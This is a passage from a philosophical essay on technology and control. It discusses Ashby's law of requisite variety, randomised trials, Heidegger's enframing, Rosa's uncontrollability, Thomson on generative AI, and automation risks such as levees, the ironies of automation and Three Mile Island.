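| Frost | 11 °C | 20 °C | On: 20 °C |
| Cold | 14 °C | 23 °C | On: 23 °C |
| Cool | 17 °C | 26 °C | Off: 17 °C |
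| Mild | 20 °C | 29 °C | Off: 20 °C |
| Warm | 23 °C | 32 °C | Off: 23 °C |

The farmer has reduced six possible temperatures to three, and he can't do better. The proof assumes that under any one response, different disturbances give different outcomes, so no temperature appears twice in the same column of the table. A given temperature can therefore appear at most twice in the whole table, once for each setting. Since there are six kinds of weather, the farmer must end up with at least 6 ÷ 2 = 3 different temperatures. In general, with *r* disturbances and *c* responses, the number of outcomes cannot fall below *r* ÷ *c*.

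Ashby called this the law of *requisite variety*. To get the same temperature in all six kinds of weather, the farmer would need at least six settings. A heater that could add 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 or 15 °C would keep the greenhouse at 23 °C throughout. So keeping an outcome fixed whatever happens requires a controller with at least as many responses as its environment has disturbances. Ashby uses "complete control" for something stronger, the power to produce any of the outcomes at will, which would require the farmer to have a cooler as well.

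To control an outcome, a system needs enough responses, and they must be the right ones. A radio can be tuned to a hundred stations, but none of those settings will warm the greenhouse. A strong heater doesn't help either if someone has locked it at half power. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system could do from what it will actually do, and hold that only the second counts towards control.

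The assumption often fails, and the law then requires fewer responses. In one of Ashby's puzzles, a butler knows only that one of three guests is coming to dinner. Sherry will please two of them and gin the third, so he needs only two bottles to be ready for any of them. Similarly, thick greenhouse walls might make frost and severe frost feel the same inside. *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls this protection buffering and subtracts it from the variety the controller must handle. The farmer can also accept a wider range of temperatures. If tomatoes do well anywhere between 15 and 25 °C, his three temperatures are equally good and two settings are enough.

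Ashby says that no invention can overthrow his law, because it is a theorem about tables and doesn't depend on experiment. That is true, but for the same reason we can't learn from the law alone how many disturbances the real world contains. To conclude that nobody can completely control an economy or a climate, we also have to assume that it produces more relevant disturbances than any controller has responses. This is very plausible. For example, a planning office of a few thousand people can't respond separately to everything that millions of other people do.

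This gives good support to the fourth premise's claim that complete control is unattainable, but none to its claim that the pursuit of control defeats itself. The law implies that a third heater setting could bring the farmer closer to his goal. It also implies that control can be gained by making the environment less varied, as a factory does when it accepts only standard parts, or a government does when it makes everyone fill in the same form.

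### Randomness on purpose

Some modern techniques add chance where there was none. Zabell lists randomised clinical trials, scientific sampling and simulation with random numbers among the products of a twentieth-century revolution in probability. He notes that ancient peoples used randomness in games, divination and jury selection, but had no way to calculate with it.

Suppose doctors are testing whether a drug works. If they choose who gets it, they may give it to the stronger patients, who would have recovered anyway. If they toss a coin for each patient, the choice does not depend on the patient's strength or anything else that affects recovery, including factors nobody has thought of. The two groups will still differ a little by chance, but the doctors can calculate how large such differences are likely to be.

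In 1948 Britain's Medical Research Council published a trial of the antibiotic streptomycin for tuberculosis that used random numbers to assign patients to treatment. After six months, 4 of the 55 patients on streptomycin had died, against 14 of the 52 who had only bed rest. If the drug had made no difference, random assignment would have produced so few deaths in the streptomycin group less than one time in a hundred. The Hippocratic treatise *On the Art* defended medicine against critics who thought that patients recovered by luck, but it had no evidence as good as this.

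Developers also use randomness to train AI systems. Most current systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers start the weights at random values because parts of the network that began identical would receive identical corrections and never learn to do different jobs. The training program then draws a random batch of examples, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the errors on that batch, makes the changes and repeats the process with another batch. A batch of 1,000 examples from a set of a million gives only a rough estimate of the best changes, but it takes a thousandth of the computation needed to use the whole set. The program can therefore make many rough adjustments with the computation needed for one exact adjustment, and this usually improves the network more.

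This would also work in a universe without chance. Computers usually generate "random" numbers from a formula, and anyone who knows the formula and its starting value can reproduce them. The numbers still work because they only need to be unrelated to the patients' health or the content of the examples.

### Hui on machines that use accidents

In *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines*, the philosopher Yuk Hui (2023) thinks that learning machines have a new relation to contingency. He contrasts them with a mechanical watch, in which each gear moves the next and the whole watch stops if one gear fails. A *recursive* machine uses the results of its own operation as input for the next round. In Hui's account, a learning machine can pick out contingent events, such as noise and failure, and use them to improve how it makes decisions.

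A spam filter is a simple example. When a new kind of fraudulent e-mail gets through, users mark it as spam, the filter adjusts its weights, and similar messages stop arriving. The filter improves through the kind of accident that would only have damaged the watch.

Hui tends to treat feedback and learning as one development, but a thermostat uses feedback without learning, and responds to its thousandth cold draught exactly as it did to its first. His thesis is about learning machines, but even these may not leave any more room for chance. The filter needs unexpected cases to improve, but each one makes the next of its kind less unexpected. Someone who believes that the purpose of technology is to eliminate chance could accept everything Hui says about recursion and describe it as the most efficient method yet. Hui's best reply would be that new kinds of unexpected cases keep coming, since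 the fraudsters also learn.

Hui also points out that these machines still need people to judge which decisions were right. Without those judgments, a machine would have no error to correct. Some of this work goes to low-paid workers in developing countries, and Hui says that critics of capitalism who complain of too little automation often overlook these workers.

### Dewey against certainty

The American philosopher John Dewey thought that people had been looking for the wrong kind of safety. In *Escape from Peril*, the opening chapter of *The Quest for Certainty*, which is based on lectures he gave in Edinburgh in 1928 and 1929, he says that people in a dangerous world have sought security in two ways. They have tried to win over the powers that decide their fate, at first with sacrifices and rituals and later with an attitude of devotion. They have also invented practical arts that use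 the forces of nature for protection, such as building houses to shelter them from the weather.

Dewey complained that philosophers had ranked these arts too low. As he explains in *Philosophy's Search for the Immutable*, they thought real knowledge had to be certain, and practical action is never certain to succeed. So they looked for knowledge in things that never change. The Spectator's 1930 review describes the philosopher in Dewey's story as a man humiliated by the limits of action who builds a world of thought safe from chance. According to the Gifford Archives' *The Quest for Certainty*, Dewey believed the resulting division between theory and practice held back human progress.

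Dewey proposed giving up certainty and making good things more secure by acting, watching what happens and revising the plan. In *The Supremacy of Method*, he calls uncertainty primarily a practical matter. It arises in situations that may turn out well or badly, and it makes people impatient to act. Using intelligence means acting indirectly, by investigating the situation and testing a response before committing to it. A doctor who doesn't know what is causing a fever can order a test, try the likeliest treatment, and change it if the patient doesn't improve. Her patients do better than those of a colleague who settles on a diagnosis and sticks to it, even though she never becomes certain.

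This is feedback, except that the doctor can also revise her goal. If a cure turns out to be impossible, she can aim for comfort instead, whereas a thermostat can't change its own 20 °C setting. Dewey wanted much more control, but he rejected the demand for a guarantee. The weakness of his method is that it relies on people noticing mistakes in time and surviving them, so they can't learn by trial and error how to deal with a fire that burns all 10,000 houses.

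### Chance or luck?

If the second premise means that technology in general aims to remove chance events, these techniques refute it. An insurance policy doesn't stop fires, Shewhart's inspectors let 16 relays a day fail, and the doctors who ran the streptomycin trial deliberately put chance into it.

A defender can restate the premise in terms of luck, meaning chance that helps or harms someone. Which house burns is still a matter of chance, but an insured family's savings no longer depend on it. The weather varies as much as ever, but the tomatoes in a greenhouse survive. Random allocation makes doctors less likely to mistake luck for the effect of a treatment. On this version, modern technology leaves chance in place, and even uses it, to keep the things people care about from depending on luck.

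The restated premise fits the evidence much better, but it is less distinctively modern, since Greek doctors and helmsmen also wanted their results to depend less on luck. The range of methods is new, and so is the fact that some of them work without anyone predicting or preventing the individual event.

It is also unclear how far the aim of reducing chance extends. Shewhart's manufacturer stops improving his process when further improvement costs more than it saves. He may stop because of the price of better machines rather than because his desire for control is moderate. In the 1980s the electronics company Motorola started a programme called Six Sigma, with a target of 3.4 defects per million opportunities, far stricter than the 4% in the relay example. The target could reflect a general desire for control or just a calculation that faulty electronics lose customers. To distinguish these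 explanations, one would have to find people who keep reducing chance after it is no longer worth the expense.

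## The claim that modern technology as such seeks complete control

In *The Question Concerning Technology*, a 1953 lecture in Munich, Heidegger argues that modern technology depends on an outlook in which everything appears as something to order and use. He thinks engineers, customers and critics of technology all share this outlook without having chosen it, and he doesn't accuse any of them of wanting too much control. On this view, a factory that stops improving its process when improvement costs too much is no counterexample, because its managers already treat machines, workers and customers as quantities to balance against each other. Rosa makes a claim about societies instead. He thinks modern people and institutions try to bring everything under control, and that the world comes to feel dead to them as a result.

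### The power plant on the Rhine

Heidegger's argument has five steps:

1. People usually define technology as a means to an end and as something humans do. This is correct, but it misses what technology essentially is.
2. To make or use anything, people must already see the world in a certain way. Technology is at bottom such a way of seeing, which he calls "revealing".
3. Modern technology reveals everything as a stock that stands ready for further use.
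4. Nobody decided to see things like this, and nobody can stop just by deciding to.
5. Getting better control of technology therefore won't help, because people who want this are treating technology itself as one more thing to have at their disposal.

"Seeing" is a simplification. Heidegger means that things themselves show up differently in different ages, and he denies that this revealing happens only in people's heads.

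Heidegger explains revealing with the example of a silver chalice for religious sacrifices. Philosophers had long listed four causes of such a thing: the silver, the shape, the ritual it serves and the silversmith. Later ages took the smith, who produces the effect, as the model for all causes, and Heidegger thinks this was a mistake. On his reading of the Greeks, the smith considers how the silver, the shape and the ritual belong together, and so lets the chalice appear. This knowledge, more than his skill with a hammer, makes his work a craft.

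This is doubtful as history. Heidegger says Aristotle had no concept of a cause that produces an effect, but Aristotle's examples of causes include the father of a child and, more generally, whoever makes a thing. The main idea doesn't depend on Aristotle, though. A carpenter and a firefighter notice different things about the same wooden staircase, and what they notice affects what they do with it.

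To show what is special about modern technology, Heidegger contrasts old and new ways of working. A peasant sows grain, leaves it to grow and watches over it, whereas modern agriculture is a "mechanized food industry". Miners stockpile coal so that its heat will be available to make steam to drive a factory. The old wooden bridge over the Rhine joined the banks and left the river as it was, while the hydroelectric plant turns the river into a supplier of water pressure. Heidegger grants that the Rhine is still a river in a landscape, but only as a sight on call for tour groups.

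He calls this stock *Bestand*, which his translator renders as "standing-reserve". He calls the outlook *Gestell*, an ordinary German word for a rack or frame, usually translated as "enframing".

Heidegger says that a windmill differs from modern technology because it doesn't unlock energy in order to store it. This test gives the wrong results, because medieval millers dug ponds to store water for dry weeks, while the power stations on the Rhine use the river more or less as it flows and store very little. A better test is whether people work when power is available or expect power to be available when they want it. The miller grinds when there is wind or water, but the people who run an electricity grid expect power whenever customers switch something on, and they plan for the river only as a number of megawatts.

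Enframing also doesn't require removing chance. Heidegger was writing after quantum physics had made chance part of the theory of matter, and he says that physicists have had to give up picturing nature in the old way. But he thinks they will never give up the demand that nature "remains orderable as a system of information". By that standard, an insurer who can't say which houses will burn still makes the fires orderable by expecting about 100 a year and comparing that figure with the premiums. Heidegger's version therefore fits insurance and statistics much better than the claim that technology aims to eliminate chance. But it is less of a claim about control, because something can be available for use without anyone controlling how it turns out.

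### Why he thinks better control is no answer

Heidegger observes that the will to master technology becomes more urgent the more technology threatens to slip out of human control. Suppose a town builds a dam, then worries that it might burst. The town installs sensors, pays a company to monitor them, and trains a team to stand by day and night. Each step is sensible, but together they leave the town with more equipment and people to keep in readiness than before.

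One of two dangers Heidegger sees in enframing is that people who treat everything as stock end up treating each other as stock. He points to the phrase "human resources" and to talk of a clinic's supply of patients. His example is a forester who measures felled timber and walks the same paths as his grandfather, but now works for an industry that needs cellulose for paper. The paper goes to newspapers, which supply the public with opinions. Heidegger adds that people never become *mere* stock, because they also do the ordering. In *The Turning* he says that people now lend a hand to technology, though it keeps looking like a means in their hands.

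The other danger is that enframing drives out every other way for things to appear. Someone who has only ever thought of the Rhine as a source of electricity doesn't know that anything is missing. Heidegger considers this worse than the danger from lethal machines.

Heidegger's argument gives the town no reason to remove its sensors. A family living below the dam wants it to hold, and better control makes that more likely. Better control would not help if the problem is that people see nothing in a river except pressure. Heidegger needs that problem to be more serious than the danger of a burst dam, but he mostly asserts that it is, and someone who has lost a house to a flood could reasonably disagree.

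His alternative is hard to turn into advice. He rejects both pushing on blindly with technology and cursing it as the work of the devil. He also denies that enframing is an unalterable fate, because a person who notices that everything appears as stock no longer assumes that things can appear only that way. He quotes the poet Hölderlin, who wrote that where there is danger, what saves us also grows.

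Heidegger thinks art is the most promising source of help. The Greeks used *techne* for the fine arts as well as for crafts, so he considers art close enough to technology to confront it and different enough to show what technology leaves out. He asks his audience to compare the river in Hölderlin's hymn "The Rhine" with the river in the power plant. He admits that nobody can tell whether art will succeed, and he says that human action alone can never remove the danger. In a 1955 speech in his home town, he was more practical and said that people can use technical devices while staying free to let go of them at any time.

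### A vaccine, a violin and a dam

Many philosophers of technology deny that all modern technology shares a single outlook. Andrew Feenberg, in *Questioning Technology* (1999), complained that Heidegger writes at such a level of abstraction that he cannot tell electricity from atom bombs. The worst example comes from Heidegger himself, who had joined the Nazi party in 1933. In an earlier version of the lecture, given in Bremen in 1949, he said that mechanised agriculture was in essence the same as the production of corpses in the gas chambers. The 1953 lecture keeps the remark about agriculture but drops the comparison. If a theory of technology's essence can't distinguish mechanised farming from mass murder, it misses a difference more important than anything it identifies.

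Feenberg also argued that users help decide what a technology is. In the 1980s the French telephone service gave households millions of small terminals called Minitels, mainly so that people could look up phone numbers and other information. Users soon turned them into a way to chat with strangers, often about sex.

The American philosopher Don Ihde preferred to describe the different relations people have with particular devices. People look *through* spectacles and soon forget they are wearing them. They *read* a thermometer, which shows that it is cold without making them feel cold. A heating system works in the background, and they notice it only when it fails. Peter-Paul Verbeek, a Dutch philosopher, objected that Heidegger explains devices by the outlook that made them possible and ignores what they do once they exist. One of Verbeek's examples is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. It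 lets parents see a child before birth, but it also presents the child as a possible patient and gives the parents decisions that their own parents never faced.

A dam, a vaccine and a violin are hard to fit under one description. The dam turns a river into a resource. The vaccine prompts the body to defend itself, and the vaccinated person can then forget about the disease. The violin takes years of practice, goes out of tune in damp air, and never gives its player complete control of the sound.

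Heidegger anticipated this objection. He says that steam turbines and radio transmitters appear within enframing. They are not examples of it in the way that oaks and birches are examples of trees. So showing that devices differ does not refute him. His defenders can add that even the violin appears as stock in the right setting. For a concert agency, a violinist is available on 12 June for a certain fee. A health ministry sees the vaccine as doses in a freezer and a target for the share of children to vaccinate.

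This reply defends the theory but creates a serious problem for it. The violin is not stock for the woman playing it on the evening of 12 June, even though she lives in the same age as her agent. So "everything now appears as stock" is false if it means that nothing appears in any other way. If it means only that anything *can* appear as stock, it is true, but it was also true before modern times. In the first century BC, the Roman writer Varro listed farm slaves as tools that can speak, alongside oxen and carts.

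A defender will say that the Romans did this with some things and we do it with far more. That is plausible, but someone would have to count to show it, and Heidegger did not want his thesis to depend on evidence of that sort. When he considers the objection that modern physics began in the seventeenth century and machine technology only in the second half of the eighteenth, he accepts the dates but says that the essence of technology came earlier, because it was already at work in the physics. Dates can't support his claim if he doesn't let them count against it. His account is still a good description of an outlook that dominates some institutions, such as electricity companies and personnel departments, and is weak or absent elsewhere.

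### Rosa's snow

Rosa opens his book with the first snow of childhood, which comes rarely and transforms a familiar street without anyone having done anything. According to a summary of the book, people can't make snow, command it or plan for it reliably over any length of time. They can't keep it either, because it melts in the hand and turns into ice in a freezer.

A ski resort tries to control snow in all four of the ways Rosa distinguishes. Weather stations and forecasts make the snow visible. A road and a cable car make it reachable. Snow cannons make it manageable by covering the slopes when none has fallen, and lift passes make it useful to the resort's owners. Skiers have paid for snow, so they ask for their money back if the slopes are bare, whereas a child who wakes up to find no snow is disappointed but doesn't feel cheated.

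Rosa's argument is roughly that modern societies stay stable only by growing, which D'Ambrosio reports he calls "dynamic stabilization". To grow, he says, they have to bring more and more of the world under control, down to people's sleep and daily step counts. But he thinks things matter to people only through *resonance*, in which something touches a person, the person answers it, and the encounter changes them in a way they could not have planned. Nobody can produce resonance on demand, so a society that succeeded in controlling everything would live in what the publisher's description of Rosa's book calls a dead world. Rosa also thinks the attempt at complete control creates new things that nobody controls.

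Rosa's argument depends on the claim that control destroys resonance, and the example of snow supports that claim less well than it seems to. If the child's father hired a snow cannon and covered the garden during the night, the child would wake up just as delighted. The father would have controlled this snow completely, but for the child it would still be chance. So it may only matter that the person experiencing a thing doesn't control it, and then a technological society could go on delighting people as long as it surprised them. Rosa could answer that the delight would not survive the discovery of the cannon in the garage. That is probably true of snow, but it is less true of a surprise party, where finding out that friends planned everything makes it better.

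Sleep is a better example. A review in Front Porch Republic points out that people who try to make themselves fall asleep stay awake, and that the harder they try, the worse it gets. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed other states like this, including spontaneity and having forgotten something. They come about as by-products of doing something else, and trying for them directly gets in the way. But Elster noted that people can often produce them indirectly. A bad sleeper can take a pill, or keep regular hours and a dark bedroom. Insomnia therefore shows only that effort can be the wrong way to control sleep.

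Rosa doesn't recommend giving up control altogether, and the snow example shows why he couldn't. To respond to something, a person has to be able to reach it and do something with it. Children can walk out into fresh snow and roll it into a ball, though they can't decide when it falls. An avalanche is even less controllable, but a person buried under one can't have a meaningful encounter with it. Similarly, a beginner on the violin produces only noise, while a good player can make music but can't dictate how a particular performance will go. Rosa therefore thinks the best part of life lies on the border between what people control and what they don't.

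This makes Rosa's position more sensible but less definite. If half-control is best, then anyone who has too little control would benefit from more, and Rosa has to say where the middle lies. No single answer could be right for everything, since most people would like complete control over whether their brakes work but less over what their friends say.

Rosa's argument ends with his claim about "monsters of uncontrollability". Whether more control produces more accidents and crises has to be tested against evidence, but Rosa also makes a psychological claim that doesn't depend on the answer. According to the publisher's summary on Akademika, trying to control the world leads to frustration, anger and despair, which people then express in acts of political aggression.

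Rising expectations are one way this could happen. A passenger whose train is due at 14:07 is annoyed by 14:15, but a traveller in 1800 whose coach was due some time before dark would not have noticed an eight-minute delay. Control over travel has increased enormously, and so has the number of times it visibly fails. This is one of Rosa's better points, because it explains how people could have more control than ever and feel that they have less. Still, the train passenger arrives sooner, and few would trade places with the coach traveller.

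### Who can afford to be surprised?

Rosa may have described a problem of comfortable people and attributed it to modern life in general. In 2025 the World Health Organization and UNICEF estimated that about 2.1 billion people lacked safely managed drinking water. For a family that carries water home from a well, a tap would make water visible, reachable, manageable and useful, and it is hard to name anything of value that it would take away. Even enjoying the first snow depends on having a warm house, because snow is a threat to somebody sleeping in a car.

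He has some answers to this. The family at the well falls short of half-control, so his theory supports giving them the tap. He also doesn't think greed keeps people striving for more. The Convivial Society's *The Paradox of Control* quotes him as saying that "the fear of having less and less" drives them. In *Resonance*, the longer book that preceded this one, he supports an unconditional basic income, which would give everybody some protection from that fear and make it easier to leave more of the week unplanned.

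But the appeal to fear weakens Rosa's claim that the desire to make the world controllable is the driving cultural force of modern life. If people keep extending control because they would otherwise lose what they have, they may not desire control at all.

For example, suppose two ski resorts each earn €3 million a year and rely on natural snow. Snow cannons would cost each resort €500,000 a year. They wouldn't attract any new skiers to the region, but a resort that had them would take €1 million of business from one that didn't.

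| | The other resort has no cannons | The other resort buys cannons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No cannons | €3 million | €2 million |
| Buys cannons | €3.5 million | €2.5 million |

Each owner earns half a million more by buying, whatever the other resort does. So both buy, and each ends up with €2.5 million instead of €3 million. The owners now have much more control over the valley's snow, although both might prefer to leave it to the weather.

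In a case like this, the result looks just like a society obsessed with control, even though nobody in it is obsessed. Rosa recognises both desire and competition as causes, since he also describes control as something that institutions need to survive. If the cause is desire, people can learn to want something else, and his advice to stay open to what they can't control makes sense. But under competition, an owner who follows that advice while the other doesn't loses customers, so the two resorts would need an agreement not to use snow cannons or a law against them.

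Heidegger describes a forester who serves the paper industry whether or not he knows it, and takes this as a sign of enframing. Competition between timber companies would also explain it, and an economist could check whether foresters work differently where companies compete less.

### Generative AI and settling for 70 percent

*Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI* (2025), by the American philosopher Iain Thomson, is one of the fullest attempts to apply Heidegger to AI. It distinguishes two periods that are easily confused. On Thomson's reading of Heidegger, people in early modern times saw themselves as subjects who had to master a world of objects. Later they applied the same techniques to themselves, and so became resources to improve along with everything else. A man who learns to drive a lorry is mastering a machine. If an app then scores how he brakes and when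 he rests in order to get more deliveries out of him, he has become a resource to improve, and so, probably, has the manager who reads the scores.

Thomson's account helps clarify the word "control" in Heidegger's theory. Mastery requires someone in charge, but in the later period Thomson identifies, the aim is *optimization*, which he describes as getting the most for the least, and that can continue with nobody in charge.

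Thomson is unimpressed by predictions that AI will destroy humanity and by predictions that it will save it. He thinks the belief that people can control the future, and should do so by imposing their values on it, is a large part of the problem. He makes this criticism of *The Age of AI*, in which Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher write that "we must shape it with our values". These technologies seem to stay out of control, which he thinks reflects Heidegger's claim that nobody directly controls how the world shows up for people in a given historical age.

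Thomson's own worry is that people will get used to what AI produces and lower their standards to match. He credits this idea to his teacher Hubert Dreyfus, who used to say that the danger is that we will become like computers, not that they will become like us. Thomson imagines a reader who orders stories in the style of favourite authors, with the reader as the hero. He guesses charitably that such a story might one day be 70 percent as good as one by a real novelist, but it would arrive at once, and the reader could demand as many sequels as he liked.

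Thomson supports this with a small test. He asked ChatGPT-4 for the plot of a film in which an AI breeds obedient humans, and thought the result might be a decent start for a screenplay. A successful Hollywood writer told him it was full of clichés and close to plagiarism. When Thomson asked the same system about subjects he knew well, he often found its answers shallow or false. So people may be worst at noticing the missing 30 percent in the subjects they know least about, which for students includes most subjects.

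The objection from comfort applies here too. For a pupil whose parents can't pay for a tutor, the alternative to 70 percent is nothing, not 100 percent, so the pupil should take the 70 percent. The figure also dates quickly, because Thomson's examples come from the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, which much stronger systems have since replaced. The weakest part of his case is his forecasts that AI writing will never come near that of the best novelists and that self-driving cars will stay far worse than the best drivers.

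Thomson's better argument is that on-demand fiction leaves people's tastes unchanged, however good the stories become. A story on order gives readers more of what they already like, whereas a library exposes them to books they would never have thought to ask for, and some of these change what they like. This is a fair warning about one way of using AI, but a reader could also ask a chatbot for an excellent novel far outside his usual tastes.

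Thomson accepts that people can use technology against enframing and thinks they already do. A telescope or a pair of glasses can show them something they would otherwise have missed, and a synthesizer can help a composer find a new kind of music. He includes chatbots among these examples. When students cheat with AI, he thinks their outlook matters more than the device. Cheating is rational if they regard education as a way to get the best-paid job for the least work, so he proposes teaching them that education is for developing their own abilities to work on problems they care about. This is a more usable form of Heidegger's free relation to technology. It is also a large concession, because if a telescope and a chatbot can both work against enframing, then modern technology as such does not consist in the pursuit of control.

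Chatbots seem to have the half-controllability that Rosa asks for, since anyone can reach one and nobody can predict exactly what it will write. But unpredictability alone can't be enough for resonance, because a slot machine is unpredictable too. Rosa also distinguishes resonance from an echo, and thinks the other side must have a voice of its own and be able to contradict. A chatbot that agrees with whatever its user believes fails this test, however surprising its wording. One that tells a user his business plan won't work, and maintains this when he argues, comes closer to passing. Whether it would then have a voice of its own or only a good imitation of one depends on what Rosa means by a voice, and he developed that idea for people, music and mountains before such chatbots existed.

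## How more control can create new dangers

Rosa's phrase "monsters of uncontrollability" covers dangers that arise in several different ways. A levee can draw people into a floodplain, and an antibiotic can leave some bacteria alive. A remedy for one danger may do nothing about another.

### Building behind the levee

Suppose a river floods a town's land in one year out of ten, and each flood destroys property worth 10 units. The expected loss is 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit a year. The town builds a levee (an earth bank) that cuts the yearly chance of a flood to 1 in 100. If nobody builds anything new, the expected loss falls to 0.1 units a year. But the land now looks safe, so people build houses and shops there until a flood would destroy 200 units of property. The expected loss is then 0.01 × 200 = 2 units a year, twice what it was before the levee, even though the levee works as designed.

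KTH's *Floodplain dynamics in the Jamuna river, Bangladesh* traces this *levee effect* to the American geographer Gilbert White, who described it in 1945. In Bangladesh, for example, many people moved in behind new levees at the village of Char Jabbar after they were built in 1964. In November 1970, a cyclone sent water over the levees, and about 6,000 people died.

In *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management*, Ding, Lin and colleagues tested whether levees generally attract building. They used a national database of American levees and decades of yearly land-cover maps to compare urban growth before and after each levee was finished. Growth sped up by 62% on the protected floodplains and by 29% in the surrounding counties.

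The county figure suggests that some of the extra growth would have happened anyway. Even the difference between the two figures may not be due to the levees, since a town might put a levee where it already plans to build. Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, tried to isolate the effect of levees by comparing the change in house-building after a new levee with the change in areas that had none. They found that new levees raised the rate of building by more than 50%, and the effect shrank over time but lasted for decades.

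This is far less than the twentyfold growth in the example. Suppose property on the floodplain would grow by 2% a year without a levee and 3% a year with one. After fifty years, the original 10 units would grow to about 27 without the levee and 44 with it. The expected loss would then be 2.7 units a year without the levee and 0.44 with it, so the levee would still prevent most of the damage. Because the levee cuts the chance of a flood tenfold, the expected losses would be equal only if the floodplain held ten times as much property with the levee as without it. That could happen on empty farmland beside a fast-growing city, but neither study suggests that it is typical.

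Expected loss also leaves out what people gain from living there. In the first example, 190 extra units of property come with one extra unit of flood damage a year, which may be worthwhile. But the rare flood now destroys 200 units at once, much like the wildfire that burned all 10,000 of the insurer's houses. People may also be less prepared for it. American households buy about 20% less flood insurance once they have a levee. When the Jamuna flooded in 2017, death rates were two to three times as high in the better protected areas that researchers compared, but those rates are based on fewer than ten deaths in total, so the difference may be due to chance.

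*Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, by Ding and colleagues, found that the levee effect weakened and then reversed from the late 1970s. The researchers attribute this to laws restricting floodplain development, though the laws may not be the only cause, since American rules are more lenient about land behind a levee that meets the 1-in-100 standard. They also acknowledge that they measured urban growth, not flood risk. Still, the reversal suggests that a country can have levees without filling the land behind them with development. According to the Tyndall Centre's *Policy decisions, not just climate change, will shape China's future flood risk*, the projected number of people in China exposed to coastal flooding by 2100 depends more on where people build than on which assumption about sea-level rise is used.

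### Operators who no longer operate

People behind a levee may stop preparing for floods, and people who supervise machines may lose the skill to take over from them. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described how this loss of skill happens in process plants and cockpits, where a computer does the routine work and a person steps in when something goes wrong. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator.

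An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots, corrects too much and overshoots the other way. This skill fades without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may be a beginner again when he has to take over. By then the process is probably behaving strangely and needs more skill than usual. He also knows less about what it has been doing than if he had been running it by hand. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an emergency leaves no time for that.

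Monitoring an automatic system is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. A good automatic controller may also mask a fault. If a tank starts to leak, the controller can pump in more liquid and keep the level steady until the pump reaches its limit, so the operator learns of the leak too late to deal with it calmly.

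Bainbridge argued mostly from the psychology of skill and gave little data on accidents, but a well-known later case fits her argument. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that height, pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, and all 228 people on board died. Some evidence also comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues reported in 2025 on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found growths of the relevant kind in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. Patients weren't assigned at random, so differences between them may explain part of the drop.

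Automation can still be worthwhile even if it causes a large loss of skill. Suppose pilots face 100 emergencies a year and mishandle 1% of them, which causes one crash a year. Now suppose an autopilot handles 95 of these perfectly and leaves the 5 hardest to pilots who are out of practice and mishandle 10%. That gives one crash every two years on average. The pilots would have to mishandle more than 20% of the remaining emergencies before automation made flying more dangerous.

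Bainbridge suggested that operators work by hand for part of each shift or practise on simulators. A simulator can't reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so she wanted operators to learn general strategies as well. Her final irony is that the most successful systems, which almost never need a person, may need the most spending on training. That spending could easily look wasteful. Almost three decades later, *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) used case studies from three fields to find where the ironies persisted.

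### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened correctly but then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Another instrument indicated that the reactor had plenty of water when it was in fact losing water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling, as they had been trained to do. About half of the core melted before someone who had just arrived worked out what was wrong. Very little radioactivity escaped.

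The sociologist Charles Perrow based a theory on this accident. In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopaedia article about the theory, he counts four failures. Three had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and the operators could easily have dealt with any one of them alone. He thinks such accidents come from two properties. A system has *interactive complexity* if its parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned, and *tight coupling* if trouble spreads quickly because there is no slack to stop it.

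| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Simple interactions** | Assembly line: a fault in the middle doesn't combine with one near the end | Dam: people understand the break but can't contain it |
| **Complex interactions** | University: surprises are common, but a colleague can replace an absent teacher | Nuclear plant: small faults combine and spread before anyone understands them |

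Perrow holds that systems with both properties will eventually have accidents that no amount of effort could have prevented. He calls these accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system works, though they may be very rare. Adding safety devices doesn't solve the problem, since each device is another part that can fail. Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that the usual precautions can help create new kinds of accident. In 1966, for example, a piece of metal that engineers had added to a reactor near Detroit for extra safety broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

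Perrow's well-known theory covers fewer disasters than people might expect. He excludes the chemical leak at Bhopal, the explosion at Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, because people made large, avoidable mistakes in each case. Most of the accidents people remember were therefore ordinary and preventable.

Perrow also thought that dangerous organisations face a dilemma, because tight coupling calls for quick orders from the centre, but only people close to the machinery can understand an unexpected combination of faults. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) found that American aircraft carriers seemed to manage both. Carriers have a strict hierarchy, yet even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck must stop flight operations if he sees a danger, and nobody punishes him for a false alarm. Almost the whole crew changes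 every forty months or so, which keeps everyone either teaching or learning and avoids Bainbridge's problem of skills that nobody uses. When the Navy saved money by cutting two weeks from one ship's preparation, the researchers saw the risks go up.

Aircraft carriers may not be a real counterexample, however. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that a carrier in peacetime isn't tightly coupled, because it can delay or divert its planes, and that landing on one is fairly dangerous anyway. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that the units in the original research were not necessarily typical of their organisations.

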